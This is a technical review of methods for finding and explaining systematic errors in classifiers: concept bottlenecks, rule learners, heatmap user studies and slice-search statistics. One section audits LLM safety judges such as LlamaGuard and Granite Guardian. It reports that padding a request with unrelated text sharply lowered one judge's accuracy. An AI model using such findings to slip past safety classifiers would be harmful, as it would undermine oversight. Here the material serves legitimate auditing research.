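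If a developer trains a concept bottleneck model only to diagnose an ordinary network, the explanation comes from a different model than the one being diagnosed. Konforti and colleagues raise this same objection against Domino. In defense of their own method, they reply that researchers increasingly use dedicated models for failure analysis, and that a developer can build a concept bottleneck on top of an existing network. The argument for CB-SLICE is strongest when the concept bottleneck model is the one that people will use.

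### Misread concepts and rare combinations

Konforti and colleagues assume that systematic errors must originate in the concept predictions, because the predicted class depends only on them. Some of their clusters fit this assumption well. In one MNIST-Sum cluster, the model mistook the right-hand 3 in a pair of threes for a 2 and gave the sum as 5. In response, a developer could add more varied handwritten threes to the training data.

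One cluster in the Waterbirds dataset contains landbirds that the model wrongly predicted to be medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized are waterbirds, so this mistake makes the model more likely to answer "waterbird". The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the researchers concluded that the background alone does not determine the failure.

But this doesn't explain why the model got the size wrong. Each image in Waterbirds is a cut-out bird pasted onto a background, so it gives little indication of the bird's real size. The network may have learned to predict "medium size" partly from the water. If so, the background would still be an important cause of the error, acting through the size concept. A concept bottleneck model shows which concept was wrong, but the network that predicts the concepts is as hard to interpret as any other.

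In other clusters, every keyword is correct. The model recognised both twos in the (2,2) pairs and still gave the sum as 5. It also recognised the ones in the (1,1) pairs that were not red, but got all of these pairs wrong. It had seen only 25 of them in training, compared with 225 red pairs. A CelebA cluster of blond men follows the same pattern, because men with blond hair and no big nose are rare in the data.

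These failures contradict the premise that errors originate in the concepts. When the concept predictions are right, the error must come from the step that turns concepts into a class. In MNIST-Sum, that step is a single layer of weights, which can add two digits but learned the wrong answer for combinations that were rare in training. A more accurate premise would be that errors pass through the concepts.

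The method does not need the stronger premise, because it looks for concepts that affect the answer whether or not the model predicted them correctly. The distinction it reveals is useful because the remedy for a misread concept is to train the concept predictor better, while the remedy for a rare combination is to add more examples of it. To tell the two apart, the developer needs the true concepts for the misclassified images.

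CB-SLICE's keywords are still not a complete failure rule. Each cluster contains only misclassified images, so its keywords may also describe images the model gets right. The same objection applied to Plumb and colleagues' zebras. For example, the sequentially trained model classified 76.9% of blond men correctly.

The researchers support the keywords with selected examples. In one cluster of misclassified women, CB-SLICE named concepts that the model had used, while two rival methods, Bias-to-Text and Domino, returned "native" and "man". A stronger test would correct the misread keywords in every image of a cluster and count how many errors disappear, which concept bottleneck models make easy.

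### Checking a classifier's rules before deployment

A developer who knows a classifier's decision rules can look for bad rules before the classifier makes any mistakes. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) built a classifier whose rules can be inspected this way, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR). During training, CMR learns a rulebook in which each rule requires, forbids or ignores each concept. For a new image, one network predicts the concepts, another chooses a rule based on the image, and a program answers yes if the predicted concepts satisfy that rule.

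Suppose that a traffic-light detector has only two rules:

- Lit lamp and pole
- Lit lamp, dark and no shop sign

A program can prove that this detector reports a traffic light only if it has predicted a lit lamp, because both rules require one. But the rule with the pole ignores shop signs, so the program cannot prove that the detector never reports a traffic light when there is a shop sign. The developer could change that rule to forbid shop signs and continue training.

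Debot and colleagues ran simple checks of this kind. In a model that adds two digits, they confirmed that no rule required one image to show two different digits at once. In a CelebA model with 12 concepts, they confirmed that it never predicted wavy hair for someone it had predicted to be bald. Their program tried every combination of concepts, which is practical for 12 because there are only 4,096. They suggest standard verification software for larger problems.

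These proofs apply to the predicted concepts, not to what is in the photograph. If the detector mistakes a reflection for a lit lamp, it can report a traffic light that isn't there and still satisfy every rule.

The rules also explain positive answers better than negative ones. CMR can answer no by choosing any rule that the concepts don't satisfy, even if that rule has little to do with the image. An engineer can therefore trace a false alarm to a rule, but when the classifier misses a traffic light, the engineer may learn only that the network chose an unsuitable rule. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that the method focuses on explaining positive answers.

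A more fundamental problem is that the choice of rule can bypass the concepts. A rulebook could contain one rule that ignores every concept, one that requires them all and one that forbids them all. The network that chooses the rule could then produce any answer, by choosing the first rule, which always holds, for yes and whichever of the other two fails for no. Debot and colleagues use this argument to prove that CMR can be as accurate as an ordinary network. They discourage such rules by rewarding rules that resemble the concepts in the images where those rules are applied.

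This freedom helps when concepts are missing. In one test, CMR had to predict whether celebrities were male, had black hair and had wavy hair. It got all three right for 63.2% of portraits, compared with about 50% for standard bottleneck models and 65.3% for a network without concepts. CMR's accuracy also stayed high as the researchers removed concepts. But if a classifier keeps its accuracy with hardly any concepts, its decisions must depend heavily on how it chooses a rule, which nobody can read. An auditor should look for rules that accept almost anything and count how often CMR chooses them.

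Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid this bypass in *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification*. Their Concept Rule Learner (CRL) rounds each predicted concept to present or absent, and only these rounded values can affect the answer. Its layers combine them into rules using "and" and "or". Each rule that the concepts satisfy adds a fixed weight to each class, and CRL predicts the class with the highest total.

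CRL learned to distinguish benign from malignant skin conditions using 48 concepts labelled by dermatologists. Its rules linked ulcers, crusts and visible small blood vessels to malignancy, which agrees with clinical knowledge. A dermatologist could review such rules in advance, but no single rule determines the diagnosis. To prove that the classifier never calls a certain combination of concepts benign, a program would have to add up the weights of all the rules that apply.

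Poor concept predictions also limit what a review of the rules can achieve. CRL predicted the skin concepts with 92.8% accuracy, but its average F1 was only 52.4%. F1 combines the share of reported cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model finds. It leaves out correct predictions of absence, which can raise accuracy when most concepts are usually absent. A sensible rule about ulcers does little to prevent errors if the model often misses ulcers or reports ones that aren't there.

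### Rules for language-model judges

Many companies use a language model as a judge, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. These judges have no explicit rulebook. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes GloVE, a method intended to extract one.

GloVE first explains individual verdicts. A separate language model suggests concepts in favour of each possible verdict. A program then removes words from the text to find which ones affect the judge's answer, and another model discards any concept that those words don't support. In one example, a judge wrongly classed a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. According to the explanation, it did so *because* of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", *despite* the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

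GloVE turns these explanations into general rules by grouping similar concepts and replacing each group with a broader concept. A checking program estimates whether each original concept implies its replacement. The final rules have the form "harmful if it involves X, despite Y".

The main test of such rules is fidelity, the share of texts for which they give the same verdict as the judge. Gajcin and colleagues measured it for two judges and compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to influential words:

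| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

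GloVE matched Granite Guardian at least as well as GELPE did on every dataset. It matched LlamaGuard better than GELPE did only on SafeRLHF, although its F1 scores were much higher on BeaverTails, OpenAIMod and XSTest. The highest fidelity scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are less impressive than they look because both datasets consist of harmful requests, so a single rule that labeled everything harmful would agree with a competent judge most of the time. Fidelity was much lower on XSTest, which tests whether a model flags harm too readily and is therefore more useful for finding false alarms.

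Even a small gap in fidelity can be serious for an audit, because the judge's errors may be on the texts where the rules disagree with it. On SafeRLHF, the rules disagreed with the judge, Granite Guardian, on 16% of texts and were 3 percentage points less accurate. Since there are only two possible verdicts, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. So in every 100 texts, only the judge was wrong on about 6 or 7, and only the rules were wrong on 9 or 10. An auditor who studied the rules would miss those errors by the judge and might blame it for errors that only the rules made.

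The same problem affects another of the paper's results. Adding unrelated text around the OpenAIMod examples reduced Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules rose slightly. The rules fail to reproduce a serious fault in the judge, which is a weakness for an auditor, although Gajcin and colleagues count this result as a strength of the rules.

GloVE is therefore better for finding possible flaws in a judge than for showing that the judge is safe. If a rule such as "harmful if it mentions weapons, despite a video game context" looks wrong, an auditor can write new questions about weapons in games and check the judge's verdicts on them.

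### Expert rules attached to a separate classifier

Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, start instead with rules written by experts. Their system, FLUENT, explains an ordinary image classifier's answer by choosing the expert rule that best fits the image. The rule for a green metallic sweat bee requires a green head and thorax and pollen on the hind legs, and excludes a fuzzy body or dense hair on the hind legs. FLUENT also highlights where the required features appear in the image.

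FLUENT allows for mistakes by both the classifier and the separate networks that detect the concepts. It gives each rule the score

P(classifier's answer | rule's class) × sum of [P(detected concepts | true concepts) × P(true concepts)]

where the sum covers every combination of true concepts that satisfies the rule. FLUENT then divides each score by the total for all the rules.

Suppose that bumblebees have fuzzy bodies, sweat bees do not, and half of all bees are fuzzy. The classifier answers "bumblebee", as it does for 95% of bumblebees and 10% of sweat bees. The detector finds no fuzz, as happens for 5% of fuzzy bees and 90% of the others. The bumblebee rule scores 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.024, and the sweat bee rule scores 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.045. FLUENT would show the answer "bumblebee" with the sweat bee rule, at 65% confidence.

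The rules chosen for a classifier's answers sometimes point to a different class. On real bee photographs, one classifier was right 99.7% of the time, but the rules pointed to the correct class only 85.8% of the time, so at least 13.9% of its answers came with a rule for a different class. On artificial images, another classifier was right 39.0% of the time, while the rules pointed to the correct class 85.3% of the time. Where the rule and the answer differ, the rule cannot have been the reason for the answer, and Mirhaji and colleagues state that FLUENT does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning.

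A developer could still use disagreements between the classifier's answer and the rule to choose images to inspect. This would have worked well for the weak classifier on artificial images, where the rules were usually right. On the bee photographs, the rules were less accurate than the classifier for all 12 networks tested, so most disagreements would have been false alarms. These figures may overstate FLUENT's performance, because the researchers estimated its error rates partly from the images they used to test it.

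### The cost and coverage of concept labels

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes the human effort of labelling concepts as a major limit on the size of the datasets researchers can use. Medical concepts are especially expensive to label because they require specialists.

Another model can supply the concept labels, but then the objection to outside descriptions partly applies again. Konforti and colleagues used CLIP to label the concepts in MetaShift. The trained classifier used those concepts in its decisions, so the keywords are more closely connected to the errors than Domino's phrases are. But CLIP's labels determine what the concepts mean, so if CLIP often labels sunny rooms as outdoors, the classifier will learn the same mistake.

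Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that their list of concepts must be complete enough to describe the failures as well as the classes. If no concept represents low winter sun, for example, CB-SLICE cannot identify it as a cause. It may still show that a detector failed to recognise lit lamps, so the engineer would know where the process went wrong but not which photographs to collect.

### Information hidden in concept scores

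Leakage can make even a complete list of concepts misleading. A model trained to predict the concepts and the class together might learn to give "rain" a probability of 0.91 in photographs with a traffic light and 0.93 in photographs without one. Both scores correctly indicate rain, but the final step can also use the small difference between them to predict the class. An intervention on "rain" would then show a large effect that comes from the traffic-light information in the score rather than from rain.

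Rounding removes the difference between scores such as 0.91 and 0.93, because both become "present". This is why Konforti and colleagues and Gao and colleagues use only present or absent. In their survey, Sinha and Zhang claim the opposite, that rounded concepts leak significantly more than probabilities. They attribute this to a 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues, which Konforti and colleagues cite as evidence that rounding reduces leakage. Sinha and Zhang probably reversed the finding, since a rounded value cannot carry more information than the probability it came from.

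Rounding does not prevent leakage entirely. During joint training, a model could still learn to mark an unimportant concept as present whenever that helps it predict the class. With more than 100 concepts, as in Waterbirds, a few such signals could be hard to notice. Training in sequence makes this less likely, because the concept predictor is fully trained before training of the final step begins.

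Gao and colleagues expected models with less leakage to work better on new data, and tested this on skin images from a different collection:

| Model | Concepts passed on as | Accuracy, original collection | Accuracy, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | Probabilities | 76.4% | 62.4% |
| Rounded concept bottleneck | Present or absent | 73.5% | 63.8% |
| CRL | Present or absent | 76.0% | 73.5% |

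CRL's result is impressive, but it is little evidence about leakage. The rounded bottleneck lost less accuracy than the standard one mainly because it started lower, and the two did about equally well on the new images. CRL's advantage more likely comes from its rules or how they were trained. That advantage was also smaller in F1 score than in accuracy, with CRL at 63.4% and the standard bottleneck at 57.5%.

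Concept names can mislead even when the concepts carry no hidden signal about the class. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which researchers covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and concept bottleneck models still predicted the concept. A model that predicts a red beak when the beak is hidden must be using something else, such as the rest of the bird. Developers can run the same test on the keywords that CB-SLICE returns. If "lit lamp" is still predicted after they cover the lamp, they should not treat the keyword as evidence about the lamp.

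## Explaining mistakes one at a time

One way to explain a single prediction is to cover an object in the photograph, such as a lamp, and check whether the model still predicts it. Some researchers would start with such explanations and look for general patterns later. Their main argument is that a heatmap can highlight something nobody thought to tag, such as the glare when low winter sun hides a traffic light. An engineer also needs only one mistake to study, which matters after an accident, when there may be no similar cases to compare.

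Explanations of single predictions can reveal a fault while the model's answers are still correct. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) calls such models "right for the wrong reasons". *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a classifier that relied on a source tag to recognise horses. The tag was a line of text crediting where a photograph came from. If the test photographs have the same tags as the training photographs, the fault does not show up in the accuracy. A search for failure rules could find it only by comparing photographs of horses with and without the tag, so someone would first have to add the tag to the list of concepts.

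Lapuschkin and colleagues found the pattern by grouping similar heatmaps from many photographs. The case is good evidence that heatmaps contain useful information, but weaker evidence that a person will notice it in a single heatmap.

### Finding the change that would correct a mistake

A heatmap of a missed traffic light may highlight a wet road without showing whether the problem is the water, the reflections or the colour. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) instead work out how the concepts in an image would have to change for the classifier to get it right. In one example, a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog. Their method gives "stripes" a high positive score, meaning stronger stripes would make the answer "zebra" more likely, and "polka dots" a negative score, meaning fewer polka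 dots would also help.

The method changes the network's embedding of the picture, not the picture itself. The researchers find each concept's direction in the embedding in the standard way, usually from 100 images that show it and 100 that don't. They then shift the embedding of the misclassified image along a mixture of these directions and let the rest of the network finish its calculation. An algorithm looks for the mixture that minimises

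−ln(probability of the correct class) + 0.1 × (sum of the sizes of the changes) + 0.01 × (length of the whole shift)

A change of 1 equals the largest amount of the concept in the example images. The first term falls as the correct answer becomes more likely, and the other two keep the list of concepts short. The algorithm can't add a concept that is already present or remove one that is absent.

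Suppose that the invented traffic-light detector gives a signal in a rainy, dark photograph a probability of only 20%:

| Change to the photograph's embedding | Probability of "traffic light" | First term | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
| Darkness reduced by 0.8 | 70% | 0.357 | 0.088 | 0.445 |
| Rain reduced by 0.8 | 69% | 0.371 | 0.088 | 0.459 |
| Darkness reduced by 0.8 and rain by 0.5 | 72% | 0.329 | 0.139 | 0.468 |

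The method would choose the second of these options and report only that the photograph was too dark. Reducing the rain would have helped almost as much, but making both changes adds more in penalties than it gains. The formula also doesn't require the answer to become correct, so the method finds a low-penalty improvement that usually corrects the mistake but isn't guaranteed to.

Abid and colleagues tested the method on 20 networks with planted faults. They trained each network on 750 images of five kinds of animal, one of which always appeared with the same object or setting, such as dogs in snow. They then used the method to explain 50 of each network's mistakes on photographs without that object or setting. On average, the planted concept was among the method's top three for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 4% for a control network without the planted link. The control's low figure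 suggests that the method responds to the network's fault and not just to the concept's absence from the photograph.

A simpler version, which tries one concept at a time, reached 91%. The full method has a clearer advantage when there are two faults. When half the dogs in training appeared with water and half with beds, the simpler version suggested adding water to a photograph that already contained it.

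These results depend on a library of 170 concepts, 168 of which the networks' embeddings represented well enough to use. When the planted concept was missing from the library, the method returned similar or related ones. Conceptual counterfactuals therefore lack the main advantage of heatmaps, which is that nobody has to list the concepts in advance.

The researchers also applied the method to a classifier of 114 skin conditions. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin and 24 of dark skin. The method listed dark skin among the three most harmful concepts for 23 of the 24 misclassified test images of this condition on dark skin. That fits the shortage of training images, but the classifier was only 20% accurate overall, so most of its mistakes must have other causes. The result was clearer for a chest X-ray classifier trained only on frontal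 views. In all 150 misclassified side views the researchers sampled, "lateral view" had the most negative score.

### Flagging a likely mistake and giving a reason

Conceptual counterfactuals require the correct answer, so they can only explain mistakes that someone has already found. Other methods use concepts to flag a likely mistake while the classifier is running. *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability* (Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson, 2022) trains a network to predict both a traffic sign's class and its concepts, such as "red" and "circle". If the predicted concepts differ from the fixed list for the predicted class, the system reports an error.

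This check can detect confusion only between classes with different concepts. The German "no passing" sign shows two cars and the "end of speed limit 80" sign doesn't, so the concept "two cars" can reveal when a classifier confuses them. It can't reveal confusion between "no passing" and "end of no passing zone", because both signs show two cars. Karimi and colleagues measure success by the share of errors that the system detects. A system that reported an error for every image would score 100%, so a developer also needs to count false alarms.

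*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) replaces the fixed match with a ranking. Its method, ORCA, uses CLIP as the classifier and gives every class the same number of concepts, *k*, which is between 10 and 25. CLIP scores the image against the concepts of all classes, and ORCA keeps the *k* highest-scoring ones. It treats the prediction as reliable if these all belong to one class and as doubtful if they come from several.

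The better of ORCA's two versions also uses the order of the concepts. With four concepts per class, the top four places have weights of 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.14, in proportion to the logarithms of 5, 4, 3 and 2. Suppose the top four concepts for a photograph are "lit lamp", "shop name", "pole" and "window", in that order. The first and third belong to "traffic light" and the others to "shop sign". A simple count is tied at two each, but the weights add up to 0.57 for "traffic light" and 0.43 for "shop sign". ORCA would predict "traffic light" with a confidence of 0.57 and flag the prediction if the developer had set the threshold above that.

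Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of correct predictions pass, then count how many wrong ones also pass. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, 71.3% of wrong predictions passed, compared with 80.2% when they used CLIP's confidence. On ImageNet, the simple count did best, with 69.2% against 72.9%. These are improvements, but most mistakes still pass. ORCA was right on half of the EuroSAT images, so in 1,000 images it would flag about 144 of the 500 mistakes, along with 25 correct answers. An engineer could trust most of its warnings but could not assume that an unflagged answer was correct.

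ORCA's explanations of mistakes are less convincing than its warnings. In one example, CLIP classifies a ship near a road as a land vehicle, and concepts such as "four wheels" and "cargo area" score highly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the road caused the error. But "four wheels" and "cargo area" describe cars and trucks, so their high scores mostly repeat the wrong answer. To show that the road was responsible, the researchers would have to remove it and see whether the answer changed.

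### Planted faults and visible mistakes

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked which faults heatmaps can reveal. They planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and tried a wide range of methods for making heatmaps:

| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo | Most heatmaps highlighted the background |
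| Wrong labels on 10% of the training images | Heatmaps looked much the same as when the labels were right |
| Later layers of the network reset to random values | Heatmaps from several methods barely changed |
| Test images unlike the training images | Heatmaps often looked like those from a suitable network |

The background fault was severe, since the network told sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures with no animals. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the background, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of one method scored below 0.08. On a second measure, which compared each heatmap with the one for the background alone, all 15 scored at least 0.78. Heatmaps can therefore reveal this sort of fault, but a developer might miss it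 by choosing the wrong method.

The methods that barely responded to reset layers have a more basic problem. If a heatmap stays the same when much of the network has lost what it learned, it can't faithfully explain how that network reached its answer.

Adebayo and colleagues then tested whether people could use heatmaps to recognise a faulty model. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Each participant acted as a quality tester at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants looked at photographs with the model's answers and heatmaps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale.

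The participants firmly rejected three of the faulty models: one trained on random labels, one with a reset final layer, and one tested on breeds that weren't in its training data. Most cited the models' visibly wrong answers as their reason, not the heatmaps. This was sensible, because an obvious mistake, such as labeling a pug a beagle, is enough reason to reject a model without a heatmap.

The fourth faulty model is a better test. Each breed had its own background in training, such as snow for Great Pyrenees, and the test photographs kept the same pairing, so the answers alone would have given little reason for doubt. The average ratings depended on the type of heatmap:

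| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Reliant on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Gradient heatmaps show how much a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, and SmoothGrad averages these heatmaps over noisy copies of the photograph. Participants who saw either kind rated the faulty model much lower than the normal one. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients, which adds up the pixel effects as the photograph gradually appears from a blank image, rated the faulty model slightly higher.

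The paper's abstract says that participants failed to identify defective models using attributions, but this is too strong for Gradient and SmoothGrad. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps of the background-reliant model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, though some still recommended selling it. No group saw the photographs and answers without heatmaps, so the ratings don't show how much the heatmaps helped. Some participants may simply have noticed the odd backgrounds.

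### Faults that the user does not suspect

Developers rarely know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed a second study around this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They wanted to resolve a conflict in the evidence. Explanations had exposed faults in demonstrations, such as heatmaps showing that a network used snow to identify wolves, but people in user tests struggled to find such faults.

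They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned one group that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. Participants saw a SmoothGrad heatmap, a concept score, a set of influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's answers. The concept score came from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept supplied by the user. The table gives the median recommendation, again from 1 to 5:

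| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led the typical participant to reject the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the rating from 4 to 3, which suggests that they raised some doubt. Influential training images did not help, since participants rated both models the same. With a warning, only the group with TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model. The warning alone did not help, so people needed both a reason to suspect the model and a way to test that suspicion.

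That result favours named concepts, but only after someone has thought of the right one. In a separate experiment on X-rays, TCAV detected a network's reliance on a hospital tag when the researchers tested for the tag, but its scores for other concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the problem. The researchers also tried ACE, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of their examples.

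The X-ray experiment also revealed how easily heatmaps can raise a false alarm. Adebayo and colleagues made heatmaps of images with a tag, both for networks that relied on it and for networks that did not. For Gradient, the similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag was:

| Images | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
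| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when it had no effect on the prediction as when it did, and for dogs they highlighted it slightly more. A developer who sees a bright patch over a tag should therefore remove the tag and check the prediction before concluding that the tag caused the mistake. Heatmaps had the opposite problem with blurred backgrounds, failing to show the blur clearly even when the researchers knew that the network relied on it. The similarity never rose above 0.35 for any of the four heatmap methods.

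One of their arguments is weaker. They compared heatmaps of images without the tag and concluded that these would not alert a developer to the tag-reliant network. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between that network's heatmaps and a normal network's was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to weak by their own guide. The heatmaps did differ, but it matters more whether anyone could recognise the difference as a fault. A developer usually has no normal network to compare against, and the user study suggests that people would struggle without one.

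Both studies tested only image classifiers and predate most current concept-based methods. Their results are a reason to test newer explanations on people, as other researchers have done with slices and rules, rather than assume that a convincing example will help users find the fault.

### Simulated users

Testing every explanation on people is expensive. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose a cheaper first step called SimEvals. They train a second model to simulate the user. It receives the information a participant would and learns to answer the same question from examples with known answers. If it can't, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and there is little point in testing it on people.

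In one experiment, the question was whether a dataset of adults' incomes contained a planted fault. In the faulty versions, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38. The simulated user saw the income model's predictions, usually with one of three explanations. SHAP and LIME both score how much each feature, such as age, contributed to a prediction, while a GAM is a simple model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. Chen and colleagues then showed groups of 20 people the results for 1,000 individuals:

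| Information provided | Simulated user, 1 individual | Simulated user, 100 individuals | Simulated user, 1,000 individuals | People, 1,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 64.8% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

SHAP and GAM were more useful than LIME both in the simulation and with people, but they helped people far less than they helped the simulated user. LIME was much the best of the three for a different task, judging whether increasing a feature would increase the model's output. It therefore makes little sense to call one method the best without saying for which task.

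The experiment is also the clearest evidence that a single explanation often contains too little information. With SHAP, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 99.8% when the simulated user saw 100 explanations instead of one. A person can't easily compare 100 lists of scores, so Chen and colleagues combined them into scatter plots for the human participants.

However, SimEvals doesn't resolve the question about unsuspected faults, because its simulated user learned from datasets that the researchers had already marked as faulty or sound. The human participants also practised on 15 examples with feedback. A developer checking a new model can't practise this way on a fault that nobody has noticed.

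### A benchmark for finding faults

Idahl and colleagues propose a shared collection of models with known faults, so that researchers can compare explanations by how well and how quickly they help people find the faults. Each fault would come from a misleading clue in the training data. The designers would have to verify that the model learned the clue, for example by showing that it does much worse on the original data. The clue should also look natural. Earlier researchers added the word "text" to positive film reviews and "video" to negative ones, which made the sentences ungrammatical, so people could spot the clue without any explanation.

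In a more natural example, Idahl and colleagues removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a collection of film review sentences. A language model trained on the rest learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a positive review. On test sentences with that word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

Heatmaps of those sentences highlight "movie", which makes the fault easy to see. But fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contain the word. Someone reading explanations at random would have to read at least 21 for an even chance of seeing one such sentence, and about 90 for a 95% chance. They would probably need to see several before they recognised a pattern. Many earlier tests showed participants only examples that contained the fault, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be to a developer with thousands of ordinary predictions to check.

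### From single explanations to a failure rule

Choosing better examples would save time, but even many good explanations don't amount to a failure rule. Heatmaps only mark regions, so a person has to recognise that the bright patches in different photographs show the same thing. Clustering helps with this, as it did for the horse photographs. Conceptual counterfactuals are easier to combine because they use a common list of concepts. Abid and colleagues also offer a version that finds one set of changes for a whole batch of mistakes.

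Counting how often each concept appears in these explanations could still give the wrong rule. The invented traffic-light detector misses 32 signals in rainy, dark photographs, and its error rate is high only when rain and darkness occur together. Removing either one would therefore correct many of these mistakes, and the penalties in the formula favor listing only one. The method might report darkness for 16 of the photographs and rain for the other 16. A developer who counted the reports would conclude that the detector had two separate weaknesses and miss the combination "rainy and dark".

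Like clusters that contain only errors, explanations of mistakes leave out the images that the classifier got right. For example, the 150 chest X-rays show that "lateral view" consistently explained mistakes on side views, but they don't show how often the classifier failed on side views.

To get from explanations to a failure rule, a developer has to turn recurring explanations into concepts, mark those concepts in every test image, and compare the error rates of their combinations. GloVE merges explained verdicts and CB-SLICE clusters errors by concept, which automates part of the first step. For the traffic-light detector, the developer would have to mark rain and darkness in all 1,000 photographs, including the 900 where the detector found the signal.

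## Whether a rule found by searching is a real weakness

Once a developer has marked the concepts in every image, a program can compare the classifier's error rates on millions of combinations of concepts. Some combinations will have high error rates only because a few difficult images happen to share those concepts.

### How many false rules chance produces

PRIME searches about 100 tags per class for rules of up to four tags. The number of possible rules with one, two, three and four tags is

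100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 = 4,087,975

Most of these combinations match too few images to be eligible. Suppose 10,000 of them match exactly 30 images each, and the classifier has no systematic errors, so it gets 20% of images wrong whatever their tags. With its usual threshold of a 30-point drop in accuracy, PRIME would flag any slice with at least 15 errors in its 30 images. Each slice has about a 0.023% chance of this, so 10,000 slices would produce about two false rules.

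The result depends heavily on the size of the slices:

| Images in each slice | Chance of 50% or more errors | False rules among 10,000 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 328 |
| 20 | 0.26% | 26 |
| 30 | 0.023% | 2.3 |
| 60 | 0.00002% | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.000000002% | almost none |

PRIME's minimum of 30 or 100 images therefore gives good protection against rules that are entirely false. HiBug2 accepts slices of 10 images and doesn't require a 30-point drop, so luck could explain many more of its results. False rules also tend to come in groups because slices share images, so one search may return none while another returns a dozen versions of the same chance result.

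PRIME bans redundant tags, which removes many of these versions but usually leaves the original false rule. This is because removing any tag from a false rule adds images with the normal error rate of 20%, so accuracy rises and every tag looks necessary.

A more common problem is that searching exaggerates real weaknesses. A slice of 30 images with a true error rate of 40% will have an observed error rate of 50% or more about 18% of the time. A search that keeps only slices with observed rates of at least 50% will report this slice only in those cases, so the developer will think it is worse than it is.

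### Slice Finder's two tests

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, designed Slice Finder to guard against false rules during the search. It compares each slice with all the data outside it and applies two tests. One is a significance test, which calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing such a large difference if the slice were no harder than the rest. The other requires a minimum effect size, because with enough data even a trivial difference is statistically significant:

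effect size = √2 × (average loss in slice − average loss outside) ÷ √(variance in slice + variance outside)

For the invented traffic-light photographs, counting each miss as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0 gives:

| Slice | Error rate | Error rate outside | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy and dark | 40% | 7.4% | 0.83 |
| Rainy | 20% | 7.5% | 0.37 |
| Dark | 18% | 7.3% | 0.32 |
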